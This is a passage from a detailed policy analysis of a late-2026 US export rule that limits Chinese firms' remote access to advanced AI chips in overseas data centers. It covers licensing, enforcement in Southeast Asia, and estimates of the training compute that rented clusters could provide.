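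Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the rule as requiring overseas data centers to identify their end users, which is roughly its practical effect. BIS expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries.

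This check is broader than the headquarters test. A Singapore startup with two Chinese investors who own 15% each would turn up in the check, but it wouldn't need a license for that reason alone. The difference matters most for a company that starts in Beijing and later moves its management to Singapore. Its operator would have to decide whether the headquarters had really moved and who the ultimate parent is.

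### What if the customer changes later?

Data centers often change tenants, and an exporter can't know in 2026 who will rent a chip in 2028. BIS therefore puts any later licensing duty on whoever holds the chips at that point. If an operator buys 1,000 Blackwell chips for Malaysian customers and then wants to rent them to Tencent, the owner, the operator or another party making the change must get a license first.

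The new use counts as a transfer even though the chips don't move. The duty is the same whether or not the current holder took part in the original export, so it also applies to a company that bought the servers secondhand.

BIS still controls the chips rather than the computing service, so AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) simplifies when it describes the rule as treating remote access as an export.

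### Services that were already running

Operators have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to license their existing services for large Chinese customers. The text requires them to "obtain" a license by then, so a pending application may not be enough.

The extra time seems to help only services that were running. Tencent's planned cluster at Nscale's Indonesian site had a signed contract but no chips, so it was not providing computing power.

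A separate grace period covers shipments. Chips already in transit on 19 November can be delivered without a new license if they meet certain conditions and arrive by 21 December.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement for data centers does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

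ByteDance stands to gain more from this exemption than almost any other company, because TikTok relies on a recommender system to choose the next video. Recommender systems could account for a good part of the computing in the data centers ByteDance leases from DayOne, and that computing would not need a license under section 744.24, however many chips it used. An operator in Malaysia would still need a license to import the chips.

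The same chip can recommend videos at one time and train a language model at another. Switching chips from an exempt use to a restricted one could require a license, but the operator would have to rely largely on ByteDance's description of its work. A customer could also install chips for TikTok in good faith and find a year later that the company's AI developers need them more.

If ByteDance used the Norwegian cluster only for recommendations, the exemption should cover it. Bloomberg's report that Nscale will have to apply for a license suggests that at least some of the chips in Norway or Iceland are used for other work, or that Nscale doesn't want to rely on the exemption.

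### Licenses for five countries

The second requirement is that companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The 12 million TPP threshold does not apply, so even a purchase of eight chips can require a license.

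Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia under this exemption but still needs a license to rent a large number of them to Tencent.

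The table shows how the two requirements combine. It leaves out special license exceptions, and it assumes that the supplier knows who the customer is and that the customer doesn't run a recommender system.

| Arrangement | License because of the country? | License because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian bank buys 8 H100s to use in Malaysia | Yes | No |
| Oracle installs 1,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for American customers | No, with monthly reports | No |
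| Oracle installs them in Malaysia for Tencent | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| Aolani, from Singapore, installs them in Malaysia for ByteDance | Yes | Yes |
| Aolani installs them in the Philippines for ByteDance | No | Yes |
| Aolani installs 250 in the Philippines for a startup, its only Chinese customer there | No | No |

The five countries join others that were already under a license requirement, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. The Secretary of Commerce can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If Chinese demand moved to the Philippines, for instance, Washington could extend the requirement there without writing an entirely new rule.

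BIS also threatens to penalize countries that tolerate evasion. The penalties could include import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Import restrictions could be the most serious for a country like Malaysia, which sells the United States many things besides computing power. BIS could also put foreign people and companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving American goods. These threats give a government a reason to investigate data centers in its country.

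A separate part of the BIS rule makes it harder for foreign chip factories and packaging companies to show that an advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip when its designer comes from a country under a license requirement.

### What the rule leaves outside

Chinese companies can apparently still rent chips in the United States. BIS describes section 744.24 as a control on overseas data centers, and buying chips for a data center in Texas is not an export. Oracle would therefore need a license to rent Tencent 1,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, but not in Texas.

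That is an odd result for a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap. The older restrictions on helping weapons programs and military intelligence also apply in Texas. An American provider can expect more attention from Congress than a small operator in Johor, which may discourage it from taking on a large Chinese tenant.

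The rule does not affect chips that fall outside the EAR. Few advanced chips do, because US controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology. Chips that China designs and makes itself are the most likely alternative for a foreign operator, though their legal status depends on how the factory produced them.

Developers can also move the finished model across borders, because BIS has removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. A developer that trains a model abroad on 300 Blackwell chips can copy it to Beijing without asking permission. So can a developer with a license for 10,000 chips, unless the license forbids it.

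### How the rule came about

Officials were working on a remote-access rule before the Megaspeed scandal peaked in November. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described an earlier version as a scaled-down AI Diffusion Rule that the administration might share with industry as soon as September. Around 11 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the Commerce Department was completing the text, citing two people familiar with the process.

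That draft differed from the final rule in several ways. It listed the final rule's five countries plus Norway and South Africa, 황 reported on 12 November, citing The Information. It covered chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class or better and would have required operators to check who was using them and for what purpose. Officials were still considering whether to exempt data centers run by American companies.

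Press reports still placed Norway on the list on the day BIS published the rule, including NTB's *Norge på liste over land som kan rammes av nye amerikanske KI-restriksjoner* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report that appeared only hours earlier. Norway had been one of the 18 favored allies under the AI Diffusion Rule, so putting it in the same group as Malaysia would have been a sharp change. ByteDance's cluster at Glomfjord may be the reason Norway was on the draft list. The final rule left Norway off, but section 744.24 covers that cluster anyway, which reduces the effect of the omission.

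The final rule covers more types of chips than the draft, including H100s as well as Blackwells. This matters for Tencent's lease from Oracle if many of the leased chips are older models, as the price suggests.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. The earlier reports had named the Commerce Department as the drafter. Perhaps Commerce prepared a version that the Treasury and the National Security Council then rewrote, which might explain the changes between 12 and 16 November.

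The Treasury and Commerce departments were quarreling in public at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. According to 황, Axios reported that President Trump had ordered tougher enforcement against chip smuggling but that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held the measures back. Trump acknowledged the tension on 16 November and suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, the Associated Press reported. Trump left the same day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

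Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. Earlier drafts show that the rule did not originate with the scandal, although the scandal probably affected its timing and who drafted it. The main suspicion against Megaspeed is that chips left Southeast Asia for China, which the license requirement for the five countries addresses more directly than the limit on remote access does.

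As of 5 December 2026, BIS did not appear to have amended the rule or issued detailed guidance on it, and there were no public reports of a license for a data center serving a Chinese customer.

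## Is blocking rented access wise, and can it work?

BIS can now refuse large offshore rentals to Chinese companies, but it will decide applications one at a time, so American officials still have to choose how much renting to allow. Lawmakers, companies and researchers had argued about this for years before the rule appeared. Tan summarized the debate in a May 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The case for restricting access is strongest when a Chinese company wants to train models on a large cluster, and much weaker for small customers and for running finished models.

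### The same model from a rented chip

The main argument for blocking rented access is that it makes little sense for the United States to refuse to sell China a chip but let a Chinese company use the same chip over the internet. Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored the House version of the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls, Tan writes, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party agrees. Lawler told Congress that renting gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). Mondaq notes that the Senate version's backers include both the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Ron Wyden.

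This argument is hard to answer for training, because a model trained on rented H100s is just as good as one trained on H100s the developer owns. It is less clear-cut for military uses. Tan points out that autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions need chips close at hand, while the cloud is good enough for training models and analyzing intelligence. The Chinese military would probably hesitate to send secret data to a Malaysian data center that depends on American suppliers, but it could still use a civilian model that a Chinese company had trained there.

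Renting also frees chips inside China. If Alibaba trains a shopping assistant in Malaysia, it can use its own chips at home for other work, such as serving a bank whose data has to stay in the country. If ChinaTalk's estimates are right and all the chips are equally busy, a complete ban would force Chinese companies to drop or delay a little over a third of their computing. The November rule would have a smaller effect, since it exempts recommender systems and small customers and lets BIS approve the rest.

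Some skeptics reply that individual renters are too small to matter, which is a good reason to leave startups alone but not ByteDance or Tencent. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, whose 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have about 16 times as many chips, and Tencent is leasing about 100,000 from Oracle.

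### Cutting off access later

Egan and Heim opposed a ban partly because an operator can disconnect a tenant at any time. Tan adds that Washington could use cloud controls to cut China's computing power quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but "can pull this lever only once". Acting too early would give up that leverage for a small gain. Tan suspects that this reasoning partly explains why the Biden and Trump administrations had left renting mostly unrestricted.

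Waiting to cut off access has a drawback, though, because a cutoff can stop a company from running a chatbot on Malaysian chips but can't stop it from using a model it has already copied to Beijing. If Washington had waited until 2028 to cut ByteDance off, ByteDance would have kept every model it had finished by then.

Tan's "only once" may also be too strong. BIS can tighten its licensing, relax it and tighten it again. But each round would give Chinese companies another reason to avoid American chips, so later cutoffs would probably have less effect.

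A cutoff is also hard to keep secret. Chinese companies were already trying to reserve chips abroad four days before BIS released the rule, according to The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). Signing early probably did little to protect them, because operators need a license by 17 February 2027 even for large services that were already running.

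### What American agencies could learn

Renting may also help American intelligence agencies. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can collect information about foreigners outside the country from American cloud providers. Tan writes that these providers are technically able to monitor what their customers run, though confidential computing would limit this.

The intelligence argument doesn't apply to most of the known clusters, because companies like Aolani and Indosat are not American. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third-country operators for this reason. The big exception is Tencent's lease from Oracle. If BIS refused Oracle a license, US agencies would lose whatever they can learn from that lease. Outsiders can't tell how much that is, and Tan leaves open whether such intelligence outweighs the loss of security.

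The November rule could unintentionally let the agencies monitor more of Chinese companies' computing, since those companies can apparently still rent chips inside the United States. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to use American ones, and recommended closing both routes at once. If ByteDance moved its training from Malaysia to Texas, it would keep the same computing power, but the U.S. government could monitor it more easily. ByteDance would know this, so it might move only if it had no better option.

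### Who earns the money

Nvidia argues that sales to offshore clouds bring the United States tens of billions of dollars. Those sales wouldn't necessarily fall if data center operators lost Chinese tenants, because other buyers may want the same chips. An executive at a Malaysian investment bank said that data center companies still see more demand than supply (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). But an AI chip industry insider told Yicai Global that Southeast Asia could not use all the output of its data centers without Chinese customers.

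Both could be right. Buyers in Europe or America may want the chips even if few in Southeast Asia do, in which case Nvidia would lose little and Malaysian operators would lose a lot. Teoh reports that people in the industry estimate about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market.

American companies also have conflicting interests. Nvidia earns money when ByteDance rents its chips, while American developers compete with the models that ByteDance trains on them. According to Tan's study, supporters of controls argue that renting helps Chinese developers catch up sooner, perhaps at lower cost, and then win customers around the world. Angela Luna of the American Action Forum, a Washington policy group, has warned that closing gaps in the controls could unintentionally hold back American AI innovation. That risk depends on how many harmless customers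 must go through checks, so a high threshold for checks would reduce it.

### Dependence on Nvidia

Nvidia also argues that broad access keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. Engineers who have written their training programs for Nvidia chips need time and money to adapt them to Huawei's, so they have a reason to stay with Nvidia.

Beijing is already trying to end that dependence. Tan reports that the Chinese government requires technology companies to use more Chinese chips, showed little enthusiasm for the H200, and was considering its own limits on chip imports. Renting prolongs ByteDance's dependence by letting it keep using Nvidia's best chips despite such limits. But renting also makes the limits easier for Beijing to impose, because Chinese developers can still use better chips abroad.

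The first reports after the rule fit Nvidia's warning. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which carries a Reuters story of 2 December. Reuters cited four unnamed people, and the other outlets repeated its story.

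A senior industry insider told Yicai Global that China would build new computing centers with domestic servers in 2027 even if that meant slower progress and lower returns, because no major internet company dares to fall behind. The rule may therefore slow Chinese developers for some years while giving Chinese chipmakers more customers and more money to improve. Whether this helps the United States overall depends largely on how quickly those chipmakers catch up, which neither side of the debate can know.

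### Retaliation and bargaining

China has retaliated against export controls before. In 2025, its Ministry of Commerce imposed sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, in response to high US tariffs and the extension of US export controls to more majority-owned Chinese subsidiaries. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year, which Tan considers a pause rather than a change of policy. China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, and the American defense industry needs those magnets.

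China responded to the remote-access rule on 17 November, the day after BIS released it. The Ministry of Commerce said China would take countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry accused the United States of economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the application of American law in other countries, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. Neither ministry named a countermeasure or a date, and the Ministry of Commerce also called for talks.

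Supporters of controls argue that blocking rented access would give Washington more bargaining power. If Chinese companies can't rent Blackwell chips, permission to buy the older H200 becomes more valuable to them, and Washington can ask for more in return. Tan adds that Congress could strengthen Washington's position by giving BIS the power to restrict remote access, even if BIS never used it.

Using restrictions on rented computing power as a bargaining tool is hard to reconcile with the argument that renting is a serious security threat. Washington can bargain with a control only if it is willing to loosen it, and trading the control for a steady supply of magnets would eliminate the security benefit.

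### Caps, licenses and monitoring

Several proposals would allow some renting but limit it. Tan suggests that BIS could examine license applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier-scale models. The November rule sets a much lower limit of 300 Blackwell chips.

Suppose BIS instead required a license only for a cluster that could perform 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold, within 90 days. At 40% utilization, a cluster would need about 12,900 Blackwell chips to reach that threshold, or 43 times the current limit. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would still need a license, as would Tencent's chips at Oracle if the sites are linked. INF Tech's cluster, ByteDance's cluster in Norway and Tencent's planned cluster in Indonesia would not need one.

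BIS would have far fewer applications to review, and small customers would have less paperwork. But Chinese companies could rent many clusters of 10,000 chips and use them for experiments, smaller models and inference. BIS would also have to keep changing the limit as frontier-scale runs grew.

Nvidia caps the share of its cloud partners' business that can come from Chinese customers, at 49% according to Teoh. The cap makes an operator less dependent on those customers, but it doesn't limit how much computing power they get. An operator with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies. It is also unclear how strictly Nvidia has applied the cap, since Nscale, which Nvidia backs, earned nearly three-quarters of its 2025 revenue from a ByteDance subsidiary. Nvidia may have introduced the cap later, or may measure something other than revenue.

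BIS could also vet a limited number of operators and let them serve Chinese customers within agreed limits, much as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done. The agency would have fewer companies to check, and an approved operator would have a valuable status to lose. Licenses under the November rule could develop into such a system if BIS attached reporting conditions to them. However, Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration handles chip diversion, which could make officials reluctant to approve a large rental to ByteDance under any conditions.

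The mildest option is to monitor large customers without restricting them. BIS would learn who rents how many chips, and operators would keep their customers. But monitoring doesn't slow anyone down, and half-yearly reports may arrive too late. Requiring licenses for large clusters and reports on smaller ones would address more of the objections than a total ban or monitoring alone, but BIS would still need to know who the customers are.

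### Can BIS enforce the rule?

BIS was short of staff and money even before the rule. Tan cites Government Accountability Office findings that enforcing the hardware controls had already strained the agency. It now also has to process license applications from five more countries and find out who is using chips around the world.

The Megaspeed investigation gives an idea of its speed. Tang summarizes a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice departments describe what they did:

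- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation into possible export violations.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents visited the company with Singapore police and interviewed Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

According to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist on 24 November 2026. That was about 17 months after the visit, long enough for a developer with a large cluster to complete several training runs.

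An illegal rental might be easier to prove than smuggling, since the chips are still in the data center and the operator has a contract and billing records. But BIS cannot disconnect a cluster in Malaysia, so its main option is to threaten the operator with penalties and the loss of future chips. This should work well on a company like Aolani, which expects to install 22,000 more chips in early 2027, but less well on an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

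Suppliers and banks can act much faster than the government. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after Commerce asked for its records. The Malaysian bank executive told Teoh that "no lender will touch you" once a U.S. investigation starts. If BIS can make suppliers and lenders nervous enough, it may not need to investigate many operators itself. But nervous suppliers and lenders may also turn away lawful customers.

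Enforcement also depends on what operators know about their customers, and sometimes about their customers' customers. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. The newspaper is the only source for this report, which Tan Ai Leng (2026) relays in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. If the report is accurate, Speedmatrix was YTL's direct tenant, and YTL would have had to ask about Speedmatrix's customers to learn about Alibaba. According to Teoh, Malaysian rules don't require data centers to disclose their end users.

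Concealed ownership is a bigger problem with small customers than with large ones. A startup that rents 400 Blackwell chips through an unfamiliar company may escape notice, but a cluster of 36,000 chips requires billions of dollars, tens of megawatts and a steady supply from Nvidia. Many people have to know about a project of that size, and some of them talk to reporters. The rule will therefore probably work best against the largest clusters, which matter most for training.

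### What host countries are willing to do

BIS needs help from host governments to inspect data centers, and Malaysia's position changed several times in November 2026. On 12 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He could not see which law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips.

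Johari's remark points to a gap that matters more for rentals than for smuggling, since Malaysia's export permits don't affect a tenant that uses chips remotely. The government is considering a law to monitor data centers that would require applicants for new projects to disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips. That would help investigators notice missing chips, but the plan as Johari described it would not reveal who rents the chips.

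After BIS released the rule, Malaysia moved closer to the American position. Johari said on 18 November that data center operators should comply and the government would inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had clarified the requirements. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia particularly wanted to know how the rule applied to licensing and to services for third parties. Mustaffa writes that when Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, the trade ministry went further and had the country's investment agency tell operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies.

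Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation on 1 December. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States, but would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His statement doesn't settle whether Malaysia would help BIS shut down a ByteDance cluster, because it was about where companies sell the chips they make, while the remote-access rule concerns where chips go and who uses them.

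Malaysia has strong reasons to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China and Singapore contributed about 38 billion each, Mustaffa reports. Tan had warned that host countries would object to losing business and to American control over data centers on their soil.

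Singapore has also cooperated. Its police joined the 2025 visit to Megaspeed, and its government has confirmed an investigation into whether the company falsely declared where servers were going. But according to Teoh, Singapore's authorities said on 12 November that they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. If the two governments had trouble sharing information about one company, BIS may find it even harder to track hundreds of tenants across several countries.

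### The first weeks

The earliest effects came from suppliers and lenders. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that they could not deliver their orders, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary. The Financial Times cited three unnamed people, and its report left unclear whether the halt was temporary. The industry insider who spoke to Yicai Global two days later said it was temporary.

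The pause seems to go further than the rule, which allows licensed imports and exempts American companies from the country requirement. It is unclear whether Nvidia has made an exception for American buyers. The pause affects only new servers, so Chinese tenants can keep using chips that operators have already installed.

Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. Teoh's article appeared on 13 November, before BIS released the rule, so the bankers were reacting to the Megaspeed scandal and to expected controls. Yicai Global has since reported that lenders, citing due diligence, delayed a loan extension for an unnamed company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese clients. No other outlet appears to have reported the case.

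Investors also reacted quickly. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian data center company, fell as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), which cites The Edge Malaysia. YTL Power had lost about an eighth of its market value the week before, as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed.

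Any long-term effect on construction is much harder to judge. An unnamed person in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen", but this is one person's guess. He explained that operators sometimes reserve far more electricity than they need to lock in the price, so some of that capacity might never have opened anyway. Samuel Tan, who heads a property consultancy in Johor, was less pessimistic, saying that investors had become more selective but had not left.

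Chinese companies have said little publicly. Alibaba warned on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers around the world and said it was still assessing the consequences (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent has also warned of delays and that both companies may cut back their expansion plans.

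Smaller developers may feel the effects sooner. Reuters reported in late November that the new restrictions were already disrupting startups, and that Z.ai, a Chinese AI startup, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. The rule can't have forced Z.ai's existing providers to disconnect it by then, because they have until February to get a license. Z.ai may have had trouble renting additional chips, or its providers may have become cautious early. The delay could also be unrelated to chips.

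## Could a frontier-scale Chinese training run be carried out abroad?

A frontier-scale training run is about as large as the largest runs leading US developers are carrying out at the time. If all 36,000 chips in the cluster ByteDance planned in Malaysia trained one model for three months, they could in theory perform more than half as many operations as the largest US run of known size. Under the remote-access rule, a Chinese developer without a license is allowed less than a hundredth of that number of operations.

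### The largest known runs

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American developer xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, making it the largest training run Epoch knows of. Epoch also finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run of mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Grok 4's was still the largest on Epoch's list that July. Either developers carried out larger runs and kept their size secret, or growth has slowed.

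Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave some evidence for a slowdown on 4 December 2026. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In many cases the figure was far below 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

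"Most" leaves room for larger exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 may have needed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He expects the model Anthropic will start training in January 2027 to need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These are an outsider's guesses, which he had just lowered because of McCandlish's statement.

The sizes of Chinese runs are even less certain. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Chinese developers have very likely carried out larger runs since. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If the chips were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Meituan used all of them for 60 days at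 30% utilization, the run took about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 15 times as much as V3 but only about an eighth as much as Grok 4.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

The gap between the largest data centers is easier to measure because satellites can photograph them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. They estimated its power capacity from the size and number of its outdoor cooling units, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips it probably held. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

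That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. In *Colossus 2*, Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August 2026 and expects it to reach 1.82 million in early 2027. SpaceX's AI division shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so a single developer may not have all those chips for one run.

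ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, at about 90,000 H100-equivalents, would be slightly larger than Horinger but need much less electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's power at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs about 0.85. China has plenty of electricity, so Horinger's lower efficiency is a smaller problem than the shortage of chips.

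At least one Chinese site may already be bigger than the Malaysian cluster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips at another data center in Inner Mongolia, possibly owned and used by ByteDance, and projects 388,000 for the third quarter of 2027. If ByteDance could use the whole site to train one model, it could do as much training there in 90 days at 30% utilization as in Malaysia at 40%. This assumes that the Huawei chips work reliably together at that scale, which is far from certain.

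### What could 36,000 chips do?

Suppose ByteDance uses the entire Malaysian cluster for one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the cluster achieves 40% of that:

**36,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

The chip speed may be slightly too high. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the B200 at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and the later B300 at 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The lower speed would reduce the total to 2.5 × 10²⁶. The other assumptions matter more:

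| Chips | Utilization | Days | Number format | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 40% | 90 | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 28% |
| 36,000 | 30% | 60 | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 28% |
| 36,000 | 40% | 90 | 16-bit | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 56% |
| 36,000 | 40% | 180 | 16-bit | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 112% |
| 36,000 | 40% | 90 | 8-bit | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 112% |
| 36,000 | 50% | 120 | 8-bit | 9.3 × 10²⁶ | 187% |

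The 8-bit rows are upper limits. Developers usually keep the most sensitive parts of the calculation in a more precise format, so they don't get the full doubling.

Each of these runs would use between 35 and about 230 times as much compute as DeepSeek's V3, but none would reach the 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Epoch AI's growth trend implies for mid-2026. Under the central assumptions, the cluster would need 161 days to match the training compute of Grok 4 and 16 months to reach Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next model.

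A sixteen-month run is too long to be practical, because a competitor that started a year later with faster chips and better algorithms could finish first. Developers have nonetheless been training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in the compute used per training run since 2018, according to Epoch AI. If they stop lengthening runs, that growth could slow after 2027 unless they add chips faster.

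ByteDance's cluster could do about five GPT-4-scale training runs a month, compared with more than 20 for the data center in Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. ByteDance could therefore use the cluster to train a series of good models, even if none was as large as the biggest American one.

If a developer can make a frontier model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as McCandlish's disclosure suggests, ByteDance had already planned enough chips to train several such models a year. But it would also need algorithms as efficient as Anthropic's, and McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. A Chinese developer with less efficient methods might need several times as many operations to get the same result.

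### What could 300 chips do?

The remote-access rule lets a Chinese customer use up to 300 chips of the GB200 generation without a license. At the same utilization and over the same duration, those chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 1/120 of what the Malaysian cluster could perform and a little over half of what DeepSeek needed for V3. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take them 53 years.

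Better algorithms will make those 300 chips more useful. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 let a developer get the same result with about a third of the computing power. If so, a run of 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would previously have needed 7 × 10²⁴, more than V3 used. But the developer would have to know the methods, and leading laboratories have little reason to publish them.

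A developer can also reduce the computing power it needs by training on the outputs of another company's model. This technique, called distillation, copies some of a stronger model's abilities without repeating all of its training. In July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) on ChinaTechNews. Distillation works best for catching up, so it is less useful to a developer that wants to train the world's strongest model.

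### How much of the cluster is free?

A developer rarely has a whole cluster available for one training run, because experiments also need computing power. Egan and Heim estimate that these experiments bring the total computing power used to two to four times that of the final run.

The Malaysian cluster would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it ran all year at 40% utilization. A final run that used a quarter to half of that would take 2.8 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 90-day example is therefore reasonable if ByteDance runs its experiments during the rest of the year or elsewhere.

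That leaves no chips for serving users, although ByteDance reportedly wanted to use these chips for that too. If half of them served users, the largest run would shrink to between 1.4 × 10²⁶ and 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. ByteDance could avoid some of this loss by running its chatbots on other chips, including the Chinese ones it has at home.

The later stages of training, in which the model learns from its own answers, are easier to divide among sites. Small groups of chips in different places can generate those answers and send them to a central cluster, as long as each site regularly receives the latest version of the model. A developer could use its large Malaysian cluster for the first stage and chips in Norway or Indonesia to generate answers.

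### Training across several sites

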